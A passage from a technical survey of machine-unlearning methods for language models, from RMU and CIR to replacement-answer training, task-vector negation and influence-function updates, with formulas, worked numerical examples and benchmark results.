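F is the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on the forget set, and R is the same overlap on the retain set. The best score for F is zero, so F favors a model that declines to answer over a retrained model whose guesses are partly right.

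Shen and colleagues justify LUNAR partly by saying that a retrained model would state that it can't answer, but in their own example the retrained model invented a date. LUNAR therefore suits a developer who wants clear and honest replies better than one who has to match a retrained model. The shift also preserves whatever distinguished one forgotten contract from another at that layer, so the facts may still be there. However, they report that LUNAR withstood attackers with access to the weights.

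### Removing only what is specific to a fact

RMU and Adaptive RMU disturb whole activations, including the parts that harmless text also uses. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes such methods for ignoring which features they perturb. Sondej and Yang argue that this lack of selectivity is also why unlearned knowledge comes back so easily.

In one experiment, unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid", 84% as strongly as the first fact. An update can make "Paris" less likely by damaging the model's representation of the word "capital", or even of how such sentences end. If an attacker later fine-tunes the model on other text about the subject, the training repairs these shared representations and restores the unlearned fact.

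To test this, Sondej and Yang ran unlearning 50 times and followed each run with the same fine-tuning attack. The attack never raised accuracy on hazardous questions above the level it had reached when unlearning had increased the loss on retained text by 0.1%, so forgetting achieved by that point lasted. The attack could usually reverse any later forgetting. They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so it may differ for other models and attacks.

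Their method, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), removes the shared parts before it computes an update. The update to a weight matrix is a product of the activations entering it and the gradients arriving at its output. CIR finds the mean of these vectors over the forget set, along with their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. If m is the mean direction and v₁ to v_k are the leading components, each of length one, an activation a becomes

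$$a_{\text{pure}}=a'-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(a'\cdot v_i)\,v_i,\qquad a'=a-(a\cdot m)\,m$$

Sondej and Yang apply the same procedure to the gradients. They remove 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, and recompute the components after every pass through the data.

Suppose the activation for the French sentence is (5, 1, 0) and the activation for the Spanish one is (5, 0, 1), where the first number represents what sentences about capitals have in common. As with gradient ascent, the damage to each sentence is proportional to its dot product with the French activation. This is 26 for the French sentence and 25 for the Spanish one, so the damage to the Spanish sentence is 96% as large. After CIR removes the first number from the French activation, the dot products are 1 and 0.

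CIR also needs a loss that defines what to break. Circuit Breakers, an earlier method, lowers the cosine similarity between current and original activations, which depends only on the angle between them. Adding a large random vector can therefore lower the similarity without removing the original activation. For example, if training turns (1, 0) into (1, 10), the similarity drops to about 0.1 although the original part is still there. The dot product is still 1 in this case, so Sondej and Yang lower that instead and stop once it reaches zero. They also apply the loss to the MLP outputs before the network adds them to its running total, which improved the trade-off between forgetting and damage by 40%.

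On Llama-3.1-8B, CIR reduced accuracy after the attack by over 30 times as much as Circuit Breakers, the best alternative tested, and did about a thirtieth of the damage to general performance. It took less than three seconds of GPU time per fact. The attack made 100 passes over 80% of the facts, and accuracy was measured on the other 20%, which the model never saw during the attack. The ratio is so large partly because little of Circuit Breakers' effect survived the attack. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100%, so its lasting reduction must have been about 3% at most.

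These figures aren't comparable with those for RMU. Sondej and Yang generated three sentences from each of 347 selected WMDP questions and used them as the forget set, while Li and colleagues withheld the questions and supplied only documents. The forget set for CIR therefore contained the facts to be removed, whereas working on activations was originally attractive because nobody had to list them. This experiment didn't test whether CIR can remove knowledge of a whole field using a sample of papers.

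RMU is still a standard point of comparison. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) uses it and Adaptive RMU as its main baselines. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* uses a method that projects its updates away from retained knowledge. It reports lower WMDP accuracy and slightly higher MMLU accuracy than RMU on Llama-3-8B and Yi-34B, though RMU was the only method it compared against on those two models.

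## Training toward replacement answers

RMU doesn't specify what a model should write once the knowledge is gone, and the result is often gibberish. Other methods train the model toward a replacement chosen in advance. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, argue that lowering probabilities is not enough. If a novel contains the line "Hello. My name is Harry", penalizing the last word mainly damages the model's grasp of "my name is". After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", penalizing "Ron" makes the model switch to "Hermione". They therefore ask what a model that had never been trained on the books would predict, and call this the generic prediction.

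A fixed target also gives training an end point. If the target gives a token the probability q and the model gives it p, the gradient of the loss on that token's logit is p − q. Suppose the model gives "Ron" a probability of 0.9 and the target is 0.1. The gradient is 0.8 at first, 0.1 when p has fallen to 0.2, and zero at the target, where gradient ascent would still be pushing "Ron" down at almost full strength. If p falls below the target, the gradient changes sign and training raises p again.

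### The Harry Potter experiment

Eldan and Russinovich used the chat version of Llama-2-7B. Their forget set held 2.1 million tokens from the novels and another million from synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries. They first trained a copy of the model further on this text. The resulting reinforced model completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when nothing else in the prompt mentions the books. Tokens that became more likely are probably specific to Harry Potter, so the method lowers their logits:

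$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{baseline}}-\alpha\,\text{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{baseline}})$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose "Ron" has a baseline logit of 8 and a reinforced logit of 12. With α = 5, the value used in the experiment, its generic logit is 8 − 5 × 4 = −12. If "her" has a baseline logit of 6 and a reinforced logit of 5, the ReLU gives zero and its generic logit stays at 6, so "her" ranks far above "Ron".

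The formula fails when the extra training makes the model switch from one character to another. If the logit for "Hermione" rises while the logit for "Ron" falls, the formula penalizes only "Hermione". Eldan and Russinovich therefore had GPT-4 list about 1,500 distinctive terms with generic substitutes, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch" and "Jon" for "Harry". They ran the original model on the altered text and used its predictions as the baseline in the formula. They then trained the model on the original text, using the token with the highest generic logit as the label. The model learned to continue a passage about Harry as it would continue one about Jon.

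Training a model to replace names from the Harry Potter books with generic ones could teach it to write "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Jon.'" To prevent this inconsistency, "Who's Harry Potter? Approximate Unlearning in LLMs" left repeat occurrences of a term out of the loss and lowered the logits of substitutes for terms that had already appeared.

The final fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, compared with over 184,000 for the model's original training. GPT-4 graded completions of 300 prompts for familiarity with the books, and the score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Accuracy on seven general benchmarks fell by at most 2.6 points. Substitution alone could match the familiarity score, but it lowered benchmark accuracy more. Using the reinforced model alone failed even on basic prompts about Harry's best friends.

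Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks. The model still listed Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools, and it retained knowledge of the wizarding insult "Mudblood". They released the model so that others could look for more. Their test prompts came from passages of the novels used as training text, so the test closely resembled the training.

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, tested the released model on four-option multiple-choice questions about Harry Potter. The model scored 58.6%, compared with 66.4% for the original and 25% for guessing. The training had changed what the model wrote much more than what it could recognize. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) also concludes that removing knowledge of Harry Potter is harder than reported.

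### Averaging over other people's facts

In *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned the name substitution into a method for forgetting one person while keeping everything else in the same document. One of their targets is Wilhelm Wattenbach, a German historian born in Rantzau. The model should forget his birthplace but retain the fact that Rantzau is in Holstein.

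They treat knowledge about Wattenbach as a confounder, a hidden cause that affects both the text the model reads and the words that follow. Removing its influence means averaging over many possible sets of facts about him. They approximate these by putting other people's names in his place:

$$\hat p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_{\text{original}}(y\mid x \text{ with name } c_i)$$

If the original model gives "Berlin" the probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2 under three names, the new model is trained toward their average, 0.3. The full method uses 20 little-known names and a prompt that asks the model to draw on facts about the substitute. It also replaces the substitute's name in the output with the name of the person to be forgotten. Without that step, a model trained with Donald Trump as the substitute for the actress Dany Robin gave Trump's birth name when asked for hers.

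Liu and colleagues tested the method on 100 real but lesser-known people, using Llama-2-7B. The model answered over 90% of questions about the forgotten people with a statement that the information was unavailable, although no one had trained it to do so. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the averaging, which flattens the probabilities until a non-answer becomes the most likely reply. The method needed no retain set, but it reduced the model's general ability somewhat.

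On TOFU, however, using a single substitute name came closer to the retrained model than averaging over 20 names did. The retrained model makes fairly confident guesses, while averaging spreads the probability evenly.

### Four kinds of replacement

The replacement can be a refusal, generic text, a counterfactual fact or an altered version of the model's own output distribution. AltPO's invented answers are counterfactual facts, and Liu and colleagues average over many such facts. The table gives a rough comparison from their experiments, using unlearning scores out of 100 (higher is better) for forgetting two people. Of the two attacks, one puts up to 100 answered questions about other people before the question, and the other optimizes extra input vectors until the model starts to comply.

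| Replacement | Ordinary questions | Many-example attack | Input-vector attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 84.2 | 89.5 | 73.8 |
| Generic text, one substitute name | 75.9 | 71.2 | 74.8 |
| Counterfactual facts, average of 20 names | 86.4 | 86.7 | 75.8 |
| Original output with the true token lowered | 83.4 | 76.1 | 62.6 |

The second row shows results for a reimplementation of the Harry Potter method without the reinforced model, so it may understate the full method's effectiveness. Training toward refusals held up about as well as training toward averaged facts, but it also made the model refuse many unrelated questions. Lowering the true token's probability was the weakest defense against the input-vector attack.

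### Adjusting the model's own predictions

That last row tests an early version of UNDIAL, the method that Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024) present in *UNDIAL*. The target is the original model's output with the logit of the memorized token lowered by γ. If that token started with probability p, its new target is

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{-\gamma}}{p\,e^{-\gamma}+1-p}$$

For p = 0.9, this gives 0.31 at γ = 3 and about 0.0004 at γ = 10. The other tokens keep their original probabilities relative to one another, and the target stays fixed throughout training.

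Dong and colleagues used the method on passages that the smallest GPT-Neo model had memorized. They measured how much of the text an attacker could extract and used a metric called MAUVE to measure how closely the model's ordinary writing resembled human text.

| Method | Extraction (lower is better) | MAUVE (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.202 | 0.718 |
| NPO, mild | 0.114 | 0.685 |
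| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 |
| NPO, strong | 0.038 | 0.026 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 |

At mild settings, the two methods perform about equally well. UNDIAL does better when the developer wants more thorough forgetting, though at γ = 10 perplexity still rose from 17 to 66. The 2.7-billion-parameter model's perplexity rose much less, from 9.4 to 10.8. Lowering the scores of only nouns and named entities improved the trade-off further.

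UNDIAL is still vulnerable to the squeezing effect, in which probability shifts from the exact wording to a paraphrase. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) concludes that suppressing logits often achieves only partial unlearning. A developer could also change the logits at run time, without training.

Gandikota and colleagues look for expertise rather than particular tokens. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), runs the original model on a document with no prefix, with a prefix that attributes it to an expert on the dangerous subject (c₋), and with one that attributes it to a novice (c₊). The target for each token is

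$$P_{\text{erased}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\propto P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P(x_t\mid c_+,x_{<t})}{P(x_t\mid c_-,x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, one of them technical, and each has a probability of 0.5 without a prefix. The technical token has a probability of 0.6 after the expert prefix and 0.3 after the novice one. With η = 1, its target probability falls from 0.5 to 0.22. The experiments used η = 500, so a token that is 1% more likely after the expert prefix than after the novice one has its weight divided by about 145. The target therefore depends almost entirely on the contrast between the two prefixes.

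ELM trains low-rank adapters in a few early layers, with a retain loss and, for smaller models, an extra loss for fluency. On Zephyr-7B, it reduced WMDP biology accuracy from 64.4% to 29.7% and MMLU accuracy from 58.5% to 56.6%. RMU did about equally well on both. The methods differed more clearly in the text the models wrote about forgotten subjects, which had a perplexity under a separate model of 10.9 for ELM and 24.8 for RMU. On Llama-3-70B, ELM needed no fluency loss and reduced biology accuracy from 82.4% to 32.1% and MMLU accuracy from 77.7% to 75.7%.

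ELM also beat RMU by a wide margin on Llama-3-8B, where RMU left biology accuracy at 49.4%. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, Adaptive RMU did far better than that on the same model, so tuning may explain part of the gap. ELM's answers are fluent but not always sensible. One reply to a question about an Epstein–Barr virus protein drifted to computer viruses and video games.

### Vague answers and self-generated ones

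*ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses replacement answers that stay on topic but contain nothing private. If a user asks how fans can contact an invented person, the model should mention "conventional electronic communication channels" instead of giving an email address. Another language model rewrites each question whose answer should be forgotten in four ways, writes vague answers and checks them for new private details. The developer then fine-tunes the original model on these question-answer pairs, along with general and retained data.

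On KnowUnDo, a set of synthetic private records, 88% of ReLearn's answers about the targets counted as forgotten, and it kept 74% of the knowledge it was meant to retain. NPO with a retain loss scored 99% and 45%. GPT-4o rated the relevance of ReLearn's answers about forgotten people at 4.1 out of 5 and NPO's at 1.1. Storing the weights in a different 16-bit number format lowered the forgetting score by 18.2% for a version of NPO, apparently because its forgetting depended on very fine adjustments to the weights, but slightly raised ReLearn's score. ReLearn still left more private answers recoverable in ordinary use, and generating its data adds to the cost.

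Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, object to training on private answers, even to suppress them. Their method, Partial Model Collapse, needs only the questions. It uses model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on their own output tend to lose variety. For each question, the algorithm samples several answers from the current model, picks one, favoring those least like the model's original answer, and trains the model on it.

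Suppose the original answer has a probability of 0.8, and the algorithm draws two samples and keeps the one less similar to the original. It keeps the original answer only if both samples match it, which happens with probability 0.64. If training reproduces that probability exactly, it falls to 0.41, 0.17 and 0.03 over the next three rounds. Scholten and colleagues prove that this process converges to answers with the highest possible reward, assuming no sampling or training errors. If the original answer had a probability of 1, every sample would match it and nothing would change, but the researchers didn't encounter this in practice.

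Partial Model Collapse gave a better trade-off between forgetting and utility than all the alternatives tested, including NPO, SimNPO and refusal training, when used to remove 20 TOFU authors from three models of up to 12 billion parameters. The comparison covered 100 configurations per method. NPO also made words from the forget set less likely in unrelated Wikipedia text, by 0.12 on average, while Partial Model Collapse caused no systematic shift. In a multiple-choice test, NPO often made the correct answer the least likely option, so an attacker could find it by picking that option. However, Partial Model Collapse gives the developer little control over the replacement answers. With the simple reward in these experiments, models produced invented facts, gibberish or refusals.

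### Falsehoods, refusals and hidden answers

Replacement training can teach a model falsehoods. After the Harry Potter experiment, the model described Harry as a British actor, writer and director. A similar false biography could hurt a real person who had only asked for deletion. Wrong answers don't become acceptable to users just because a retrained model would also guess wrongly. Averaging over many names and training on vague answers both reduce the problem.

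Training a model to refuse avoids invented facts, but the refusals tend to spread to other questions. Liu and colleagues included unrelated questions with correct answers in their refusal training, and the model still refused questions it should have answered. Their averaging method handled this problem better, producing non-answers about the targets while keeping most other knowledge. For hazardous subjects, some excess refusal may be acceptable.

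A model trained to give a replacement answer may also still retain the old one. When Scholten and colleagues forced a refusal-trained model to begin its reply with "The answer is:", it revealed much of what it had supposedly forgotten. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that further training on the forget set quickly restored TOFU answers after refusal training. The same happened after gradient ascent and NPO, so this weakness isn't specific to replacement methods.

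Better targets seem to help. Partial Model Collapse withstood the forced opening much better, although Scholten and colleagues didn't test relearning. After ELM, simple classifiers could recover almost nothing about the hazardous questions from Zephyr's activations. Fine-tuning on the forget set then raised biology accuracy from 29.7% to 42.2%, well short of the original 64.4%, so some knowledge had survived or was easy to relearn. Distilling the unlearned model's outputs into a partly reinitialized or noised student can leave less of that knowledge in the weights.

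## Subtracting the data's estimated effect on the weights

Another way to forget is to estimate how training on the forget set moved the model's weights, then reverse that movement. The developer doesn't have to choose replacement answers, because a model without the forget set's contribution should answer much as a model retrained without that data would. Finding the exact movement would require retraining, since it is the difference between the original and retrained models' weights. Some researchers estimate it by fine-tuning a model on the target and measuring how its weights change. Others use the slope and curvature of the training loss to calculate where the weights would have settled without the data.

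### Fine-tuning on the target and subtracting the change

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call the measured change a task vector. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ_ft for the weights after fine-tuning on the target, then

$$\tau=\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_0,\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_0-\lambda\tau$$

Suppose two weights start at (2, 1) and fine-tuning moves them to (2.5, 0.8). The task vector is (0.5, −0.2), and subtracting it from the original weights with λ = 1 gives (1.5, 1.2). The developer tests several values of λ on held-out data, without further training.

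In their main language experiment, Ilharco and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. They fine-tuned it on online comments with toxicity scores above 0.8, subtracted the task vector, and used a classifier to measure toxicity in 1,000 of the edited model's outputs.

| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
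| Task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10 billion |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |

The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size. But toxicity is a style of writing, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether subtraction can remove facts.

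Negation is closely related to gradient ascent, which makes the difference in perplexity surprising. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) shows that one pass of full-batch gradient descent produces a task vector equal to the negative gradient times the learning rate, so subtracting that vector is a step of gradient ascent. Further passes add an error that, according to *Model Merging* (2026), depends on the curvature of the loss. The two methods then behave differently because the gradient in ascent grows as the target becomes less likely, whereas the gradient in fine-tuning shrinks and the task vector stops growing. A λ that is too large can still ruin the model, but the developer can go back and try a smaller one.

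The result also depends on how the developer fine-tunes. Kim, Han and Choe (2024) found that different fine-tuning settings changed accuracy on the forget set by up to 15 percentage points. Their method, NegMerge, combines all the fine-tuned models rather than picking the best of 10 to 30. It averages the task vectors at each weight where they all have the same sign and leaves the other weights unchanged. If three runs change a weight by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, the merged change is 0.2, but if the second change were −0.1, the merged change would be zero.

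Kim and colleagues tested this on image models only. For CLIP, which matches images with text, NegMerge reduced average accuracy on eight unwanted datasets to 20.8%, compared with 23.6% for the best single task vector, at about the same accuracy on retained images. It changed only 5–10% of the weights. Subtracting only the weights with conflicting signs caused much less forgetting, so the weights with agreeing signs store more of the target knowledge. However, agreement shows only that fine-tuning on the target reliably changes a weight, and other knowledge may depend on the same weight.

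Low-rank adapters reduce the compute needed to train task vectors and the space needed to store them. Subtracting an adapter's effect requires negating only one of its two matrices, because negating both leaves their product unchanged: (−B)(−A) = BA. In *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations* (2023), a GPT-2 model with a toxic adapter produced toxic text 34.3% of the time, and negating every parameter left that figure unchanged. Negating only one matrix reduced it to 0.1%, compared with 5.8% for the original model, while perplexity rose only from 16.44 to 16.67. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2023) tries to subtract only the harmful part of an adapter, because an adapter trained on bad text also learns ordinary language skills.

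### When subtraction leaves other knowledge alone

Negation would be perfectly selective if each task vector affected the model only on its own task, a property called weight disentanglement. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) found that CLIP comes close to this only in a small region around its original weights. Disentanglement is stronger in a linearized model, which replaces the network with a straight-line approximation around those weights. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that negation after fine-tuning in this linear form lowered accuracy on the target task by up to 13.1 points more than after standard fine-tuning, with similar accuracy on the control task.

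*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves that negation can also work in nonlinear transformers. The guarantee holds when the target task is irrelevant to the retained one and λ is not too large. The survey *SoK* (2025) adds the case where the tasks contradict each other. Neither relationship between tasks describes TOFU, where the questions about forgotten and remaining authors have the same form and mostly the same vocabulary.

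Even toxicity may not meet the condition in newer models. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found that plain negation could not detoxify Llama-2-7B without harming its reasoning and general knowledge. The paper attributes this to components that the toxic vector shares with other task vectors. It estimated the shared part from seven unrelated fine-tuned models, including ones trained on physics books and Roman novels. Subtracting only the rest of the toxic vector reduced toxicity and preserved the other abilities.

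Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked for the same problem on TOFU. They took the 30 weights that the subtraction would change most when removing two authors. For most of these, the change pointed in the direction that raises the loss on the retained authors. A smaller λ would weaken the damage and the forgetting together, so they scale each weight's change separately:

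$$w=\frac{|g_f|}{|g_f|+|g_r|}$$

Here g_f and g_r are the gradients of the forget and retain losses for that weight. If they are 3 and 1, the method applies 75% of the change, and if they are 1 and 3, it applies 25%. A second version squares the gradients first, which gives 90% and 10%. Both versions did better than plain negation on TOFU and MUSE, and in many cases they beat methods that train the model to forget.

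The vector also depends on which model the developer fine-tunes. The model that needs unlearning has already been trained on the forget set, so fine-tuning it on the same text again is a poor way to estimate what it originally learned. In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tune a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on that text. They subtract the resulting forget vector from the final model and can add a similar vector for retained data. On TOFU, the edited models behaved more like retrained models than those from existing methods did. Recent checkpoints worked best, but ones from hundreds of billions of training tokens earlier were still useful. To use this method, a developer has to keep checkpoints and a record of when the model was trained on each document.

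### Calculating the change as a Newton step

The second approach comes from influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how a fitted model would change if some data counted for less. Suppose the training loss is a sum over all examples, which splits into a forget part L_F and a retain part L_R. If training has reached the minimum, the total gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla L_R(\theta)=-\nabla L_F(\theta)$$

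The developer wants the minimum of L_R alone. Newton's method approximates a loss by a quadratic curve and jumps to that curve's lowest point, which means dividing the gradient by the curvature. With many weights, the curvature is a matrix H, the Hessian, and the division becomes multiplication by its inverse. One Newton step on the retain loss is therefore

$$\theta'=\theta-H_R^{-1}\nabla L_R(\theta)=\theta+H_R^{-1}\nabla L_F(\theta)$$

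The second form needs only the curvature of the loss on the retained data, not its gradient. Like gradient ascent, it steps uphill on the forget loss, but it multiplies that loss's gradient by the inverse curvature instead of a single learning rate.

The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 6 shows how this works. The mean, 3, minimizes the sum of ½(θ − x)² over the four numbers. To remove the 6, take the gradient of its loss at the current estimate, 3 − 6 = −3. Each number contributes a curvature of 1, so the remaining three have a curvature of 3, and the new estimate is

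$$3+\frac{-3}{3}=2$$

The result, 2, is exactly the mean of 1, 2 and 3. Classical influence functions use the curvature of the full data, because they calculate the effect of slightly reducing an example's weight in the training loss and extrapolate to removing it. Here they give 3 − 3/4 = 2.25, which is too small a change. The error is negligible when one example out of a million is removed, but it matters when the forget set is a sizable share of the data.

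With more than one weight, the curvature also shows which weights can change without raising the retain loss much. Suppose the retain loss has a curvature of 100 along one weight and 1 along another, and the forget gradient is (1, 1). An ascent step of (1, 1) raises the forget loss by about 2 and the retain loss by ½(100 + 1) = 50.5. The Newton step is (0.01, 1). It raises the forget loss by about 1, half as much as the ascent step, and the retain loss by about 0.5, a hundredth as much.

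### Approximating the curvature

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, or almost 100 exabytes at two bytes each, and the developer would still have to invert the matrix.

Most methods start from the Fisher information matrix, which for these models equals the Gauss–Newton approximation to the Hessian. It is an average of products of gradients, computed on tokens sampled from the model's own predictions. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, explain why it suits unlearning. If G is this matrix computed on the retain set, a small change δ in the weights shifts the model's output distributions on that set by a KL divergence of about ½δᵀGδ. Multiplying the gradient of the forget loss by the inverse of G therefore gives the direction that raises the forget loss most for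 a given change in the outputs on retained text. The KL penalties in gradient methods serve the same purpose, but they estimate this change from a small batch at each step.

The Fisher matrix is as large as the Hessian, so it needs further approximation. The least computationally demanding option keeps only its diagonal, one number per weight, and omits interactions between weights. Suppose two weights each have a curvature of 1 and an interaction of 0.9. Raising both by 1 increases the retain loss by 1.9, while raising one and lowering the other by 1 increases it by only 0.1. A diagonal approximation predicts an increase of 1 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the harmful change from the nearly harmless one.

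Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) keeps much of this information. For each weight matrix, it records how the incoming activations a vary together and how the gradients g at the output vary together:

$$G_W\approx \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]\otimes\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$$

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the exact block would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while the two factors together have about 34 million. The developer can also invert each factor separately. This approximation assumes that activations and gradients are independent and that different weight matrices don't interact. EK-FAC, a refinement, makes another pass over the data to correct the curvature along each direction.

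### Taking one step or many

*SOUL* (Jia, Zhang et al., 2024) found that a single influence update did not produce enough forgetting on TOFU. It attributed this to the approximations in the update and proposed taking many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient and curvature along the way. It uses Sophia, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a diagonal curvature estimate and caps the result, so that near-zero curvature doesn't produce an enormous step. SOUL works with existing losses, such as gradient difference and NPO.

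The table shows accuracy after removing 20 TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B with an ordinary optimizer and with SOUL.

| Loss and optimizer | Forgotten authors | Remaining authors | Real authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.3% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Gradient difference, ordinary | 72.8% | 76.5% | 71.0% |
| Gradient difference, SOUL | 10.3% | 72.3% | 78.0% |
| Refusal training, ordinary | 37.0% | 82.8% | 90.0% |
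| Refusal training, SOUL | 28.8% | 82.8% | 90.0% |
| NPO, ordinary | 16.0% | 80.8% | 85.0% |
| NPO, SOUL | 16.0% | 81.3% | 89.0% |

SOUL greatly strengthened gradient difference but made little difference to NPO, whose loss already controls the size of its updates. SOUL also didn't bring the model closer to a retrained one. Jia and colleagues report a perfect forget quality of 1.00 for gradient difference with SOUL, but their measure differs from TOFU's and is higher when the gap between the model's behavior on forgotten and retained questions is larger. One answer that contributed to this score was a row of opening parentheses. When McKinney and colleagues retested the method with TOFU's definition, its forget quality was about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. *Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), a competition entry, also uses Sophia, in a second phase after an influence-based update.

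McKinney and colleagues returned to a single step but used K-FAC to estimate the curvature better. They tested their method, K-FADE, by removing what Llama-2-7B had learned about 20 authors. K-FADE scored 0.85 on forget quality and 0.57 on model utility, while SimNPO scored 0.02 and 0.52. The retrained model's utility was 0.61. SimNPO had done much better in its developers' own tests, so the gap depends partly on settings. K-FADE's scores are for the step size that gave the highest product of forget quality and utility, and a developer can't identify that step size without a retrained model.

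Comparing curvature estimates is more informative because the rest of the method stays fixed. On the smaller Phi-1.5, K-FAC and EK-FAC performed about equally well and far better than a diagonal estimate, which reached high forget quality only by damaging the model. Including the forget set when measuring the curvature generally made the update less selective. This agrees with the example of the mean, where the remaining data's curvature gave the right answer.

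To unlearn hazardous knowledge, K-FADE takes eight EK-FAC steps. On Zephyr-7B, it reduced WMDP biology accuracy from 64.3% to 30.1% and MMLU accuracy from 58.4% to 57.2%, about the same as RMU. To look for side effects that exams miss, McKinney and colleagues compared the original and unlearned models on replies to 30,000 everyday instructions. The average per-token KL divergence between the original and unlearned models' output distributions was 0.029 for K-FADE, 0.053 for RMU and 0.067 for ELM.

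Fine-tuning for 200 steps on biology-related text restored nearly all the biology knowledge. However, developers who control the weights can add the saved K-FADE update to the fine-tuned model, as they would a task vector. This lowered biology accuracy again, even after fine-tuning on the forget set itself, and worked better than reusing updates from RMU or ELM. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model could therefore repeat the unlearning after each job with little computation.

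### Removing memorized text by its curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, use K-FAC to remove memorized text without a forget set. A passage that a model recites word for word depends on precise weights, so the loss on that passage curves sharply in some direction. Each passage has its own direction, so directions used for memorization look flat when curvature is averaged over the data. For example, if one text out of 1,000 has a curvature of 100 along a direction and the others have none, the average is 0.1, compared with 1 for a direction along which all 1,000 texts have a curvature of 1.

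The method measures average curvature on about 20 million tokens and splits a weight matrix into components ordered by curvature. It keeps enough of the most curved components to account for a set share of the total curvature, here 60%, and deletes the rest. Merullo and colleagues applied it to three late layers of OLMo-2 7B. They compared it with BalancedSubnet, which learns from memorized examples which weights to switch off, and with a simpler edit that ignores curvature and deletes the components that contribute least to each matrix.

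| Method | Training passages recited | Unseen quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Smallest components deleted | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Flattest components deleted | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |

The quotations are the important test because the two deletion methods needed examples of what to remove only to choose which layers to edit. BalancedSubnet had mostly learned to suppress passages like the ones it trained on. On this model, the simpler edit did almost as well as the curvature edit. Curvature mattered more on the 1-billion-parameter version, which still recited 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the simpler one.

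Other abilities also relied on the flat components. The edited model kept 95–106% of its original performance on logical reasoning, but only 74–86% on factual questions without a source text and 66–74% on arithmetic. On one word problem, it reproduced the original model's reasoning exactly but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It lost more accuracy on rare facts than on common ones, and its accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78%. The method might help a developer stop a model from reciting copyrighted text in general, but it can't remove one novel and keep another, or erase information about one person on request.

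### How well the assumptions hold

Merullo and colleagues' result also suggests a risk for influence-based methods, which deliberately move the weights in directions where the loss on the retain set looks flat. If the retain set consists of Wikipedia articles, it may appear safe to disturb an ability those articles rarely exercise, such as arithmetic.

The Newton step is exact for the mean because the loss is quadratic. In a neural network, the quadratic approximation holds only near the starting weights, and K-FADE's results on TOFU suggest that forgetting requires a larger move. After the model forgot 20 authors, its recall of the other invented authors was 0.52, compared with 0.98 for the retrained model, even though the method had measured its curvature on those authors. A K-FADE model that had forgotten ten authors began repeating "Hina" when asked which genre Hina Ameen writes in.

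Influence functions also assume that training has converged, which is why the retain gradient could be replaced with the forget gradient. Suppose training on 1, 2, 3 and 6 had stopped at 2.8 instead of 3. The gradient for the 6 would be −3.2, and the step would move the estimate to 1.73, overshooting the correct mean of 2. TOFU models have nearly memorized their fine-tuning data, so they probably come close to converging, but a large model trained only once on most of its text does not. McKinney and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the resulting error is usually unknown.

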